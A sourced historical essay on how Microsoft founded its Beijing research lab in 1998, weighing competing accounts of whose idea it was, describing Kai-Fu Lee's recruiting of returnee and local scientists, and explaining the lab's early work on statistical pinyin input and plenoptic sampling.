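# The founding of Microsoft Research China in 1998 and its renaming as Microsoft Research Asia

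## Why Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing

On 4 November 1998 Microsoft announced Microsoft Research China, a laboratory for basic research in Beijing. It was the company's first research lab in Asia and its second outside the United States. Microsoft appointed Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist known for his work on speech recognition, to run the lab, and renamed it Microsoft Research Asia in 2001. Three executives senior to Lee have some claim to have started it: Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive; Nathan Myhrvold, its chief technology officer; and Rick Rashid, the head of its research organisation. Their claims are hard to assess because most of the evidence is Microsoft's own publicity from 1998 and participants' recollections from eight or more years later.

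### Microsoft Research before 1998

Microsoft set up Microsoft Research (MSR) at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, in 1991 to do basic research, which is meant to advance knowledge and has no planned product. Central corporate labs were out of fashion at the time, and critics were calling them dinosaurs, as the journalist Robert Buderi recalls in Xconomy's *The Memo That Spawned Microsoft Research*. The usual cautionary example was Xerox, whose researchers in Palo Alto had invented the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands. Xerox gained almost nothing from the invention.

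Myhrvold addressed that objection in the 1991 memo that persuaded Gates to approve MSR, reprinted in *Festschrift for Rick Rashid on his 60th birthday* (Draves and Ash, 2012). He argued that Microsoft had grown by moving ideas that worked on big computers to little ones, and that few such ideas were left. A company that did its own research instead of waiting for universities to do it, he thought, might get a technology before its competitors, might get one that a competitor would otherwise keep to itself, and would own the patents and the know-how. He advised against any topic that offered none of these benefits. For example, he thought software that turns scanned pages into text was important but a poor choice for Microsoft, because the field was old and anyone could replace one such program with a better one.

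He wrote that he wanted "really applied research", with results in products within two to five years, yet in 1998 Microsoft used the word "basic" for its labs. In practice, the research seems to have been less tightly directed than he planned. Dan Ling, an early MSR manager, and his colleague Jack Breese recall in the Festschrift that researchers largely set their own priorities, and that some of the work had no obvious commercial use.

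Myhrvold asked for 30 people in the first year, 50 in the second and perhaps 60 in the third. By late 1998 MSR had more than 300. In a second memo, written in May 1997 and summarised by Buderi in Xconomy's *Expansion of Microsoft Research*, Myhrvold proposed at least tripling the company's investment in research. He wanted MSR to become the world's leading institution for software research, invent the technologies that computing would need in the early 21st century, and get them into Microsoft's products, and he refused to rank these goals. He also wanted most of the new people to go into new groups, because he feared that larger versions of the old groups would rush their work into products too soon. Microsoft announced the Beijing lab eighteen months after the memo, in the middle of this expansion.

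### Microsoft's position in China

Microsoft opened a representative office in Beijing in 1992. By November 1998 it had more than 230 employees in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, according to a feature on its Chinese business that Microsoft (1998) published the day after the announcement. A development centre in Beijing, with 70 staff, worked on specific Microsoft products. Microsoft's timeline of its Chinese operations lists the centre under 1995. Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who later ran the research lab, wrote in the Festschrift that Microsoft opened the lab before it had any product development in China, but the company's figures and timeline contradict this.

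Computer makers expected to sell more than 4 million PCs in China in 1998, which made China the fifth-largest PC market in the world, and sales had been growing by over 30 percent a year. But piracy made it hard to sell software for those machines. Michael Rawding, Microsoft's regional director, complained of counterfeit copies, PC companies that loaded software illegally before selling a machine, and unlicensed copying by users, "even in the large organizations". Microsoft had even helped release a pop song against piracy, which reached second place in one category of a Shanghai broadcaster's chart.

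Microsoft had an uneasy relationship with the Chinese government. It needed officials to act against piracy and promote licensed software, but it was also courting them as partners. It had recently signed agreements with several city and provincial governments to automate office work and help regulate the local software industry.

### Whose idea it was

One version credits Myhrvold with the idea and dates it to 1991. In a talk recorded for Rashid's birthday in 2012, Myhrvold said of his first memo, "It says we'll open up one in Asia within 10 years". Rashid had given Knies a similar account a few years earlier in *The Meteoric Rise of Microsoft Research*, an oral history for MSR's fifteenth anniversary. Rashid said Myhrvold had talked about research outside the United States from the very beginning and had put it in a memo to the board.

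The memo as reprinted does not support this. It does not propose a lab abroad or mention China. The only Asian country it discusses is Japan, whose technology Microsoft was following and whose electronics companies Myhrvold used as a benchmark for research staff. In *Guanxi (The Art of Relationships)*, Buderi and Huang's 2006 book about the Beijing lab, the chapter on the lab's founding starts in the autumn of 1997. Buderi wrote in Xconomy in 2014 that he could find nothing in the original proposal that envisioned a much bigger organisation.

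The memory could still be right. The plan to open foreign labs may have been in a list of projects that Myhrvold refers to but the reprint lacks, though that would be a strange place for it. Or Rashid's "memo to the board" may have been a different document from the one Myhrvold wrote for Gates. Buderi's summary of the 1997 memo in Xconomy covers topics from software testing to quantum computing but includes nothing about labs abroad, which is a little surprising, since MSR opened one in Cambridge, England, that year.

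In *Innovating in China*, his preface to a Chinese book marking the lab's first ten years, Gates says that he himself mentioned to Myhrvold that it might be good to do basic research in Europe and Asia as well as in Redmond. The English text dates this conversation only as "later" than 1991. The Chinese text puts it "ten years ago", or about 1998, which cannot be exact because the Cambridge lab was already open by then. Gates also writes that the university students he met on a 1997 visit to China impressed him deeply, and that the trip played "a pivotal role" in the decision to open a lab in Beijing. He had made a similar but more modest claim in an April 2007 speech at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which a Chinese exam-preparation site reposted as *比尔盖茨清华大学演讲* (2016). In that speech he said the students had inspired him "to support Microsoft in creating a research lab".

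A third account is less dramatic and, I should think, to most historians more believable for it.

Ling and Breese write in the Festschrift that Ling made several trips to China starting in 1995, two years before Gates met the students. He came back impressed by the growth of the economy, the improvement in science and engineering education and, above all, students' enthusiasm for computer science. Rashid told Knies that he had long resisted labs abroad because he wanted one lab to work before trying to run two or three. He changed his mind in 1996, when MSR had roughly a fifth of the papers at SIGGRAPH, the leading academic conference on computer graphics. Serious talk of foreign labs began around then, and Microsoft opened one in Cambridge in 1997 and another in Beijing in 1998.

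Two popular stories have much weaker evidence. In one, Gates decided on the lab during his flight home from China, but neither his preface nor the published passage of his speech mentions a flight. In the other, from the 2010 blog post *Bill Gates and Microsoft Research Asia*, Gates told an audience at Tsinghua in 1997 that a lab planned for India would go to Beijing instead, but the same post quotes him as saying that he decided on the lab after that visit.

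The evidence best fits a gradual decision. MSR's managers were discussing labs abroad by 1996, and Ling was already travelling to China. Gates's visit in 1997 probably won his backing for the idea, which only he could approve. The claim that Myhrvold planned an Asian lab in 1991 may be true, but it is based on memory. The purpose of each account may also have affected its content. Gates was congratulating the lab, and the Festschrift in which Hon credits Rashid with starting the Beijing lab was a birthday present to Rashid. None of the three texts that Microsoft published in November 1998 mentions Gates, Myhrvold or the 1997 visit.

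### Four motives

In retrospect, participants stress talent more than any other motive. Ling and Breese explain that many of the researchers Microsoft wanted could not or would not move to Redmond, so the company had to go to them. It had already done this on a small scale in 1995, with a group in San Francisco around the database researcher Jim Gray. *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* (Weise, 2024) reports that Gates called the Beijing lab a chance to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". In a second feature of 5 November, Microsoft (1998) counted more than 3,500 "top" computer scientists with doctorates and doctoral students at Tsinghua, Peking University and the computing institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That was about 35 for each of the 100 staff the lab hoped to have, though the company did not say how many were students or how it had decided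 who was top.

At the time, Microsoft put more emphasis on the Chinese market. People in mainland China bought more than 1.5 million PCs in the first half of 1998, and Microsoft cited a projection of 8.3 million for 2000. (Another source expected sales of 4 million for all of 1998, which fits the first figure only if sales rose steeply in the second half or the two sources counted differently.) A research lab is a slow way to profit from such a market, since its results may take five to ten years to matter. But Lee argued that researchers in China could make PCs easier to use "during, not after, the rapid expansion of the Chinese market". Rawding described a more immediate benefit, saying the lab sent "a very strong message to the marketplace" that Microsoft would keep investing.

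Another motive, closely tied to the market, was to solve problems specific to Chinese computing, above all how to enter a script of more than 5,000 characters into a computer. Microsoft already had a product that converted Roman letters to Chinese characters, but Lee thought that speech and pen input could work better. This motive comes closest to Myhrvold's tests of 1991, because a company that solved the problem first could put something in its products that competitors lacked.

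Goodwill with the government is the hardest motive to document, since companies seldom announce it. Publishers Weekly's review of Buderi and Huang's *Guanxi (the Art of Relationships)* says outright that Gates hoped to "buy some Chinese good will" along with access to talent. The 1998 publicity is consistent with that. Microsoft promised to work with the government and help China build a strong IT industry, and Rawding described the lab as an indirect sign of the company's commitment. On this point, Microsoft had moved some way from the 1991 memo, in which Myhrvold expressly set aside "status, image and philanthropy" as reasons for doing research.

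By hiring the best graduates in Beijing, Microsoft might easily annoy the universities and ministries whose goodwill it wanted. According to a profile of Lee on the Indian news site Rediff, he had to show officials that he was not just taking the best people, and he made improving the education of Chinese students one of the lab's aims.

The weight given to each motive varied by speaker and over time. Rawding, whose job was to sell software, put the growing PC market first and the scientists second. In 1998 Rashid spoke of China's population and of adapting software to its market, but in the later oral history he cited only talent as the reason for the foreign labs. The later explanation seems closer to the reasoning inside MSR, because Microsoft already had a development centre in Beijing that could adapt its products for Chinese users. It could have enlarged that centre without opening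 a research lab, and it planned to double the centre to 140 people by the end of 1999.

### Beijing or Shanghai

Some people at Microsoft leaned towards Shanghai because of its reputation for business. According to the Rediff profile, Lee chose Beijing because it had more of the top universities and was closer to important government agencies. Those advantages match two of the motives for opening the lab, talent and goodwill. Microsoft also had its Chinese headquarters in Beijing, while its Shanghai offices handled sales and customer support. Rawding also argued that Beijing would have a growing influence across the Asia Pacific.

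Lee joined Microsoft in July 1998, four months before the company announced the lab. If Lee was the one who chose Beijing, Gates could have settled on the country during his 1997 visit, but not on the city. In his preface, Gates treats the two decisions as one.

### The announcement

Microsoft presented the lab in Beijing to Chinese officials and the heads of leading research institutions. In the press release, Microsoft (1998) quoted Wu Jichuan, the minister of information industry, who endorsed foreign research centres as a way to speed up China's IT development and train its scientists. It also quoted Wang Xuan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that such centres would help China "educate and maintain talent". Both men welcomed the lab for its potential benefits to Chinese science and did not mention Microsoft's products.

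The announcement is best dated to 4 November, the date on the release. Some accounts give 5 November, the date on the two features, but in those Microsoft wrote only that it had made the announcement "this week".

Microsoft planned to invest an estimated $80 million over six years, or a little over $13 million a year. Publishers Weekly reported a figure of more than $100 million but didn't specify the period. The lab was to grow to 100 people "over the next few years", which would make it about a third of the size of Microsoft Research at the time.

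The lab had five employees when it was announced. For the tenth anniversary, Microsoft (2008) wrote that the lab "began with a dozen". Both numbers could be right if the second is the staff size when the lab officially began operations in January 1999.

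## How Kai-Fu Lee recruited returnees and local graduates

The Beijing lab had five employees and a target of 100 when Microsoft announced it. Almost all the detail about how Lee recruited the rest comes from people who took the jobs and prospered. *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang, 2016), a feature for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, gives the fullest account, based on interviews with Lee and his recruits about seventeen years after the events. Microsoft's texts from 1998 confirm Lee's career and the outline of his hiring plan, but they predate most of the hiring.

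### Lee's career before Beijing

Lee was born in Taiwan in 1961 and moved to the United States at 11 to live with his oldest brother. He earned a first degree at Columbia and then a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where, according to Rediff, he pioneered a statistical approach to speech recognition. Such a program estimates from recordings which sounds tend to go with which words, instead of following rules written by a linguist. In the press release about his hiring, Microsoft (1998) credited him with the world's first system that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker. At Carnegie Mellon he also developed a program that beat the human world champion at the board game Othello in 1988.

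After working briefly as an assistant professor, Lee spent six years at Apple, where he eventually ran the group that made the QuickTime video software and Apple's speech products. He then moved to Silicon Graphics (SGI), a Silicon Valley computer maker. He managed its Web products division and later Cosmo Software, a unit that made 3D and multimedia software for the internet.

Cosmo did badly. According to Wang, by the spring of 1998 its products were too far ahead of the market and Lee was trying to sell it. He had hoped to get its software into Windows. Microsoft wanted to hire Lee, who understood the science and had experience as a manager, but it did not want to buy the business.

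Microsoft announced Lee's hiring on 9 July 1998. The announcement gave his title as director of advanced interactive systems and did not mention China. Yet both Wang and Rediff write that Microsoft hired him to open the Beijing lab. The company probably had that job in mind already and kept quiet until it was ready to announce the lab, though it may have decided this after he arrived.

Intel also wanted to build a research lab in China, and a headhunter phoned Lee on its behalf. Lee told Wang's magazine that he expected Microsoft and Intel to dominate computing, and that he chose Microsoft because SGI had left him afraid of hardware companies. He also gave a more idealistic reason. At Carnegie Mellon, a classmate from mainland China had told him that people there were still writing programs on paper. A friend at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had described entering digitised sound by hand,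 16,000 samples for each second. Lee concluded that China had plenty of clever, hard-working people and lacked only the right conditions for them.

Lee's recollections need some care. In 2011 Fang Zhouzi, a Chinese campaigner against academic fraud, accused him of inflating his career in his autobiography. Powell (2011), in *Controversy over ex-Google China chief*, thought several of the charges petty but agreed that Lee had called himself an associate professor when he had been an assistant professor. Microsoft had stated his rank correctly in 1998. Another charge, more relevant to his anecdotes, concerned his claim that he and Barack Obama used to fall asleep in the same class at Columbia. When Fang challenged this, Lee said that he did not remember Obama being there and that other classmates had told him so later. His recruiting stories are probably more reliable about what happened than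 about the exact words anyone used.

### Who could staff the lab?

Microsoft considered sending researchers from the United States and Europe but worried about whether they could work efficiently in Beijing. Senior researchers in China were also hard to find. Wang writes that before 2000, Chinese scholars published fewer than 15 papers a year, or less than 0.5 percent of the total, at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the most influential professional society in computing.

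Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who worked for Microsoft in Redmond and helped with the early recruiting, said in Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia, Cloud Computing* (2008) that China produced many engineers but "no one knew what their quality was", especially as researchers. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, he said more bluntly that China had had no established computer science researchers for the lab to hire.

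Hon's claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's publicity of November 1998, in which the company boasted of the thousands of top computer scientists and doctoral students in Beijing. Microsoft was complimenting its hosts in 1998, while Hon was running the lab by 2018 and celebrating its progress. He also overstated his case, because the lab did hire experienced academics from Chinese universities. The publication figures support a weaker claim, that few people in China knew how to get their work into the leading international conferences.

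Lee chose to bring a small group of Chinese scientists back from abroad to lead the research and train a larger group of new PhDs from Chinese universities. Microsoft described a similar plan on 5 November 1998. Lee expected to hire the best new PhDs, who would set the direction of research with "a senior leadership team", but the company wrote that they would come "from around the world". The focus on Chinese graduates is much clearer in Wang's account, where Lee bets that 20 outstanding Chinese researchers can make things that three American geniuses cannot.

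### Refusals

Many of the scientists Lee approached abroad turned him down. The reason he remembers hearing most often was that mainland China lacked the right environment for research. If it had one, they told him, they would not have gone to such lengths to reach America. They also doubted that he knew enough to judge: "You are Taiwanese. What do you know?" Lee had in fact never lived or worked in mainland China for long.

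Wang does not name the people who refused, and only Lee reports their objection. His account is believable, though, because some who accepted had similar doubts. Harry Shum, who was born in Shanghai and grew up in Hong Kong, moved to the lab from Microsoft's headquarters. "I myself didn't believe," he told Einhorn in *Tech's Faster Boat to China*, a 2006 BusinessWeek article. He said the level of research in China had been very low when he was growing up.

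Some candidates may also have had reasons they did not share with a recruiter, such as money or their children's schooling. The number of people Lee asked and the proportion who refused are unknown. The later interviews also do not indicate whether those who stayed in America regretted it.

### The returnees

After these refusals, Lee pinned his hopes on Ya-Qin Zhang, whom many people had recommended. Ya-Qin Zhang was 32 and ran a laboratory at Sarnoff, a research company in New Jersey. He had started university in China at 12 and had become the youngest fellow in the history of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Lee wanted him as chief scientist and deputy head, partly because he thought such a prominent recruit would attract others.

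Lee phoned Ya-Qin Zhang, ready to visit him if he hesitated, but Zhang quickly made up his mind and said he was willing to go. Zhang remembers asking whether it was possible to do research in China. Lee answered that they would really be starting a business and making history, and that they should build a world-class research institute. Building something from nothing appealed to Zhang. He had also never felt that he belonged in the United States, despite 13 years abroad. He said American presidential elections could be interesting to watch but seemed to have nothing to do with him. His wife later complained that she could not understand why men with comfortable lives would throw them away.

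The news surprised HongJiang Zhang, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard in California. Two months earlier, at an academic conference, Ya-Qin Zhang had mentioned that he might return to China, and HongJiang Zhang had advised him to think it through. HongJiang Zhang had also been considering a return for some time, but he worried that Microsoft's lab might be a political gift from Gates to the Chinese government, with no serious purpose. He was also unsure whether students in China would be willing to do research to the standard he expected.

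HongJiang Zhang's suspicion about politics was reasonable, since Microsoft did want the government's goodwill. Ya-Qin Zhang seems to have changed his mind by coming to his house, drinking his wine and inviting him to Beijing to do "world-class" work on multimedia. The invitation showed that a colleague with excellent prospects in America was willing to stake his career on the lab, though it did not prove that the lab was serious. HongJiang Zhang got an answer about the students only after he had moved, when Shum told him on his first day at work that they were very good but that their theses had made Shum want to cry.

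In March 1999, HongJiang Zhang made one last visit to Beijing before moving there. His wife had asked him to photograph the neighbourhoods, schools and hospital. During lunch a sandstorm darkened the sky, and he did not dare tell her about it when he got home. He sold their house and moved the family into a flat a quarter of its size, where their two sons shared a bunk bed. He told his worried parents that the family would return to America in two years, after making some money, if Microsoft's shares doubled again, but he ended up staying.

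Shipeng Li had worked in Ya-Qin Zhang's laboratory at Sarnoff. At Christmas 1998, Ya-Qin Zhang told Li and other Chinese friends at his house that he had been back to China and that there was an opportunity there. Li found life in America rather monotonous. According to Wang, he bought his ticket a month after Ya-Qin Zhang joined the Microsoft lab. HKUST (Guangzhou)'s *LI Shipeng 李世鹏* also dates his departure from Sarnoff to 1999. Yizhao Zhang, an MIT graduate, followed a few months later from a Silicon Valley start-up, where his colleagues spent their lunches talking about shares, company listings and property.

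According to Wang, Ya-Qin Zhang's decision to join led others to follow. That fits Li's case well and HongJiang Zhang's fairly well, though he was already thinking of leaving. Other connections also brought people to Beijing. Baining Guo, a graphics researcher, joined in 1999 at Shum's urging, according to Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*.

Shum, who already worked for Microsoft, moved to Beijing in January 1999 and met Ya-Qin Zhang at an airport on the way. Microsoft's anniversary article calls Shum the lab's founder, and Einhorn wrote that he came to Beijing to launch it, but Microsoft's texts from 1998 make clear that this was Lee's job. The title has been used rather loosely. Li's university biography, for example, calls him a co-founder.

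By the lab's first anniversary party in 1999, nearly 20 scientists had returned from abroad. They went on stage together to sing "My Chinese Heart", a patriotic song popular with their generation of Chinese students overseas. It was one of the few Chinese songs Lee knew, and he joined in.

### Recruits from Chinese universities

Lee had begun recruiting local graduates before most of the returnees arrived. In January 1999, on Ya-Qin Zhang and Shum's second day in Beijing, he drove them to the lab's offices in the Sigma Building, where dozens of PhDs from China's leading universities were waiting for interviews.

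Lee also pursued some candidates himself. Xin Tong, who had a doctorate from Tsinghua, could have gone to Canada for a postdoctoral position. Lee phoned him at his laboratory and suggested that he spend two years at Microsoft first, since he would have plenty of chances to go abroad afterwards. Lee also travelled to the Harbin Institute of Technology in China's northeast to recruit Haifeng Wang, who already had other job offers. Haifeng Wang said he wanted to make technology that Chinese people could use. Lee replied that he should come to Microsoft because people all over the world used Windows and Office.

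Haifeng Wang's field was natural language processing, or software that works with human language. Nobody at the lab was working on it when he interviewed. He asked whom a new PhD was supposed to work with, and the interviewer told him he could work with Lee. Lee later worked through formulas with him at a whiteboard. The plan called for experienced leaders and young people to train under them, but Lee hired Wang before he had a leader in that field and filled the role himself.

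These recruits remember phone calls, visits and interviews, which were practical ways to choose among dozens of candidates, but none mentions a written test.

Besides fresh graduates, the local recruits included many university teachers who gave up an "iron rice bowl", the Chinese term for a secure job for life. One was Ming Zhou, who had taught at Tsinghua for eight years. According to his biography at Sinovation Ventures, the investment firm Lee later ran, Zhou had already developed China's first system for translating between Chinese and English by computer. But he was tired of research that won a prize at an official evaluation and then sat on a shelf. He remembers Lee promising him billions of users, more than any software had in 1999.

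Some recruits did not fit neatly into a plan for returnees to lead and graduates to learn. Jian Wang came from Zhejiang University to work on typing Chinese, attracted by the idea of saving every Chinese user a few seconds a day. The oldest recruit, Changning Huang, was a retired Tsinghua professor in his sixties.

Lee seems to have tailored his offer to each recruit. He offered Ya-Qin Zhang a senior post and a part in creating a world-class institute. He gave HongJiang Zhang and Shum each a research group to run. He stressed to several local recruits how many people would use their work, which was an unusual pitch for a basic research lab but suited people who felt that their university research had led to nothing.

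The lab could also offer equipment. One researcher, who later became a vice president of the lab, recalled that when he told Lee they should buy eight machines, Lee would agree. A former classmate of his, a professor in Hong Kong, had spent half a year applying for a grant before he could buy one. The recruits say much less about pay, though HongJiang Zhang's remark about Microsoft's shares suggests that money was also a factor.

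### How many people, and how recruiting changed

The number of returnees in 1999 is roughly known, but for the local recruits Wang says only that there were dozens of new PhDs, which may not include the former teachers. Microsoft said the whole lab had about 100 researchers in October 2001. Einhorn reported that by 2006 it had 200 people, 40 of them from overseas. The overseas group had therefore roughly doubled since the lab's first anniversary, but it was only a fifth of the staff.

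Accounts of the lab being overwhelmed with applicants describe these later years. In Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003), Ya-Qin Zhang said that the lab received 50 job applications a day, and more internship applications than it could count. Buderi and Huang describe 10,000 résumés arriving in a month in 2004, when the research lab and a new development centre in the same building had about 300 interns at any one time. Fifty a day is only about 1,500 a month, a gap that may reflect rapid growth, a busy month for graduates or the inclusion of would-be interns. China Daily (2004) found the lab's popularity unsurprising, because it was one of the few in China that did not press researchers to develop products. The lab did not yet have this reputation in early 1999, when Lee was still travelling to Harbin to persuade one graduate to join.

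## The first research groups and how they learned to publish

When Microsoft announced the lab in November 1998, it promised research on speech, vision, graphics, natural language and multimedia. The groups that formed in 1999 followed that list fairly closely.

### The groups

According to Wang, Lee ran the speech group himself, HongJiang Zhang ran multimedia, and Harry Shum ran a group that combined graphics with computer vision. Lee's group worked on letting people talk to a computer instead of typing. Zhang's group worked on getting computers to find things, including faces, in pictures and video. Shum's tried to produce realistic views of a scene from photographs, using little or no 3D modeling.

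Lee was also acting leader of the natural language group, whose early researchers included Haifeng Wang, Changning Huang and Ming Zhou. Several people shared the work on Chinese input, which was not really a separate group. It needed Lee's speech recognition methods, the language researchers' models of Chinese, and Jian Wang's work on how people use computers.

By October 2001 the list of research areas had changed. Microsoft (2001) gave the main areas as multimedia, information processing, user interfaces, and wireless and network technologies. Networking was new, and speech and natural language no longer had their own headings, though they may have come under user interfaces and information processing. The change was consistent with Microsoft's statement in 1998 that the people it hired would largely set the direction.

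### Typing Chinese with Roman letters

Most people in China typed Chinese in pinyin, which spells its sounds in Roman letters. Without tones, Mandarin has only about 406 syllables for more than 6,000 common characters, so each syllable matches about 15 characters on average. In *A New Statistical Approach to Chinese Pinyin Input*, Chen and Lee (2000) approached the choice among these characters much as Lee had approached speech recognition, with the program working out the intended words from an unreliable signal.

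For a given string of letters, the program looks for the Chinese text W with the highest probability. By Bayes' rule,

P(W | letters) = P(W) × P(letters | W) / P(letters)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and pick the W that maximises P(W) × P(letters | W). The first factor, from a statistical language model, is how likely anyone is to write W. The second, from a "typing model", is how likely a person who meant W is to press those keys.

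Suppose a user wants to write 我想试试 ("I'd like to try"), spelled *woxiangshishi*. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Letters typed | Candidate W | P(W), per million | P(letters given W) | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woxiangshishi | 我想试试, "I'd like to try" | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| woxiangshishi | 我想事实, "I think fact" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| woxiangshishi | 我想实习, "I'd like to do an internship" | 30 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
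| woxiangsishi | 我想试试, "I'd like to try" | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| woxiangsishi | 我想四十, "I think forty" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The first two candidates have the same spelling, so the language model determines which ranks higher. The phrase about the internship is the most likely, but its spelling ends in *shixi*, so the user would have had to hit the wrong keys. In the last two rows, the user has left out an *h*, a common mistake among southerners who don't distinguish *sh* from *s*. Older programs usually set the second factor to 1 for a correct spelling and 0 for anything else, so they would have ruled out the phrase the user wanted and printed "I think forty".

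Chen and Lee used a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it. *A unified approach to statistical language modeling for Chinese*, by Gao, Haifeng Wang, Lee and others (2000), explains that building one for Chinese was awkward because Chinese has no spaces between words and no standard definition of a word. Their program collected text from the web, built its own vocabulary and used it to split the text into words. The lab trained the model on 1.6 billion characters. On test texts from seven fields, the model's uncertainty about each character was on average equivalent to choosing among about 34 equally likely characters.

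For the typing model, Chen and Lee collected about eight hours of typing from each of 100 people, then used 90 percent of it for training and 10 percent for testing. There were too many possible misspellings to estimate one by one, so they pooled the errors letter by letter.

Without a typing model, the system got 6.82 percent of characters wrong when the letters were typed perfectly and 20.84 percent wrong on real typing, although users had mistyped only about 4.6 percent of the characters. Mistakes spread because the program relied on neighbouring words to choose each character. The typing model cut the errors on real typing by about 30 percent, to roughly one character in seven.

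Setting the program to tolerate more typing errors also caused it to make more mistakes for accurate typists, so Chen and Lee suggested adjusting it to each user's skill. They tried this on three real typists and an imaginary perfect one, and reported an average error of 10.16 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the best single setting. But the four results they list average 11.41 percent, which makes the gain about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4.

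They had more success with English words in Chinese text. Users normally had to switch modes to type these, but the program had to tell the two languages apart by itself. This is difficult because a word like *women* is both English and the pinyin for "we". The program's error rate was 4.19 percent when Chen and Lee told it where the English was, 4.28 percent when it had to detect the English itself, and 4.26 percent when it did so with a better model of English spelling.

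Chen and Lee presented the paper in Hong Kong in October 2000, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In their conclusion, they put the system's accuracy at 95 percent and called it 50 percent better than commercial systems. The 95 percent figure can only refer to clean input. The 50 percent figure was originally "up to" 50 percent fewer errors than one unnamed product when both used the same amount of memory.

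Some of this work reached users. Jian Wang and Ming Zhou told Wang's magazine that they had worked on improving Microsoft's Chinese input software, and Wang writes that the new version made fewer errors on whole sentences and later influenced the Japanese version. Shum told Taft (2006), in *A Microsoft Man on a Mission in China*, that a language model for Chinese and Japanese had come out of the lab. The timing is less clear, because in about 2002 Microsoft still listed Asian-language input among the work it "expected" to put into products. None of these accounts links the typing model or the automatic detection of English to a particular release.

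### The first SIGGRAPH paper

Shum's group aimed to publish at SIGGRAPH. Wang dates its first paper there to 2000 but doesn't give the title. It was almost certainly "Plenoptic Sampling". Of the 59 papers that the bibliographic database dblp lists in *27th SIGGRAPH 2000*, it is the only one with Shum, Xin Tong or Baining Guo as an author. All four authors gave their affiliation as Microsoft Research, China, though one was visiting from the University of Hong Kong.

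Shum had also published a paper at SIGGRAPH in 1999, on making views from pictures taken along a circular path. He had moved to Beijing only that January, so he probably did most of that work in Redmond. In his 2002 talk *(Beyond) Plenoptic Sampling*, Shum presented the two papers as parts of the same line of research.

In *Plenoptic Sampling*, Chai, Tong and colleagues asked how many photographs a computer needs to show a scene from a new position. One method, light field rendering, blends pictures taken from a grid of camera positions, without any model of the scene's shape. With too few pictures, the new view has ghostly double edges. Nobody had worked out the minimum in general, so people took far more pictures than they needed.

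Their answer starts with how objects appear to move when the camera does. If a camera with focal length f moves sideways by a distance t, a point at depth z shifts in the picture by ft/z, so near objects shift more than far ones. They then stack the pictures in order and break the stack down into its frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that compose it. If everything in the scene is at one depth, these frequencies lie along a straight line whose slope depends on that depth. If the scene has many depths, the frequencies fall between the line for the nearest point and the line for the farthest, however complicated the scene is in between.

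Taking pictures at intervals creates repeated copies of this wedge of frequencies. The copies move closer together as the cameras move apart, and once they overlap, the double edges appear. The widest safe gap between cameras is the one at which the copies just fit:

gap = N / (K × f × (1/z_min − 1/z_max))

Here z_min and z_max are the nearest and farthest depths, K is the highest frequency in the pictures (their finest detail), and N is the number of depth layers into which the program can divide the scene. If the program has only the nearest and farthest depths, N is 1. With eight layers, the cameras can be eight times as far apart in each direction.

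In one test scene, a table in a room, the formula gives a gap of 5.67 units between camera positions for a single layer of depth. The camera grid was about 700 units wide, so covering it would have taken 124 × 124 pictures, or 15,376. With eight layers of depth, 16 × 16 pictures were enough, about a sixtieth as many. The edge of a wall came out double when Chai and colleagues used 48 × 48 pictures and the conventional method, but not when they used 16 × 16 pictures and the depth information.

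The result let engineers use more pictures to make up for knowing less about a scene's shape, or the reverse, depending on which took fewer resources. It assumes a still scene, evenly spaced cameras and matte surfaces, and the authors expected shiny surfaces to need more pictures. They tested it on three scenes and presented the comparisons as images to judge by eye, with no numerical measure of quality.

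### Teaching new PhDs to publish

Tong, the second author, was one of the new local PhDs. At his first conference abroad, he saw other people's animated slides and thought his own were crude. According to Wang, other recruits' papers often opened with long passages that never reached the point, said little about what the experimental results meant, and were full of English spelling mistakes.

The training began with choosing a problem. Guo recalled in Microsoft's anniversary article that the lab wanted to do world-class research, not just more research. One problem came from a dinner at a Xinjiang restaurant, where Shum noticed that a dancer who had been on stage for several minutes was repeating about eight basic movements. He asked his colleague Yingqing Xu whether a computer could find the movements in the dance, or build a dance from the movements. They spent about a year on it. The result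 was probably "Motion Textures", one of Microsoft's SIGGRAPH papers in 2002. Its method let a virtual character dance without repeating itself, using a modest amount of recorded movement.

Supervision was close once a project was under way. Ji-Rong Wen, a junior member of HongJiang Zhang's group, reported to him alone every week and was always nervous about it. Zhang told his young researchers that they had to prove they could do first-class work.

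A paper often went through dozens of revisions. Xiaofei He, then an intern, still had drafts with Zhang's corrections about seventeen years later. Another student accepted all of Zhang's edits in Word without reading them, and Zhang swore at him. Shum's wife helped correct the group's English. Before a deadline, people slept in the office, which had five quilts for them and soon needed more.

Most people who tell these stories remember the strictness fondly. Wang's article includes no accounts from people who found it excessive and left.

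Ya-Qin Zhang also told researchers to submit only to the top five international conferences and journals, and discouraged them from competing for Chinese awards. He feared they would pick up the habit, common at Chinese universities, of writing second-rate papers to raise their totals in the citation indexes. Wen thought the policy worked because the managers were scientists themselves and could see the value of someone who published one paper in two or three years.

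The lab can't have applied the rule literally for the whole period. Zheng Chen co-wrote *Chinese Pinyin Input Method For Mobile Phone* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2000), which appeared at a specialist symposium on spoken Chinese. By about 2002 the lab's roughly 100 researchers had published more than 500 papers, according to Microsoft, far too many for five venues. Perhaps Zhang meant five in each field, or made the rule only after he took over from Lee in 2000.

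### Counting the papers

Chinese scholars had published so few papers at the leading international conferences before 2000 that one productive lab could make a visible difference. In 2000 the Beijing lab published its paper at SIGGRAPH and its pinyin paper at ACL, and at the ACM Multimedia conference HongJiang Zhang's group had what Wang calls its first breakthrough.

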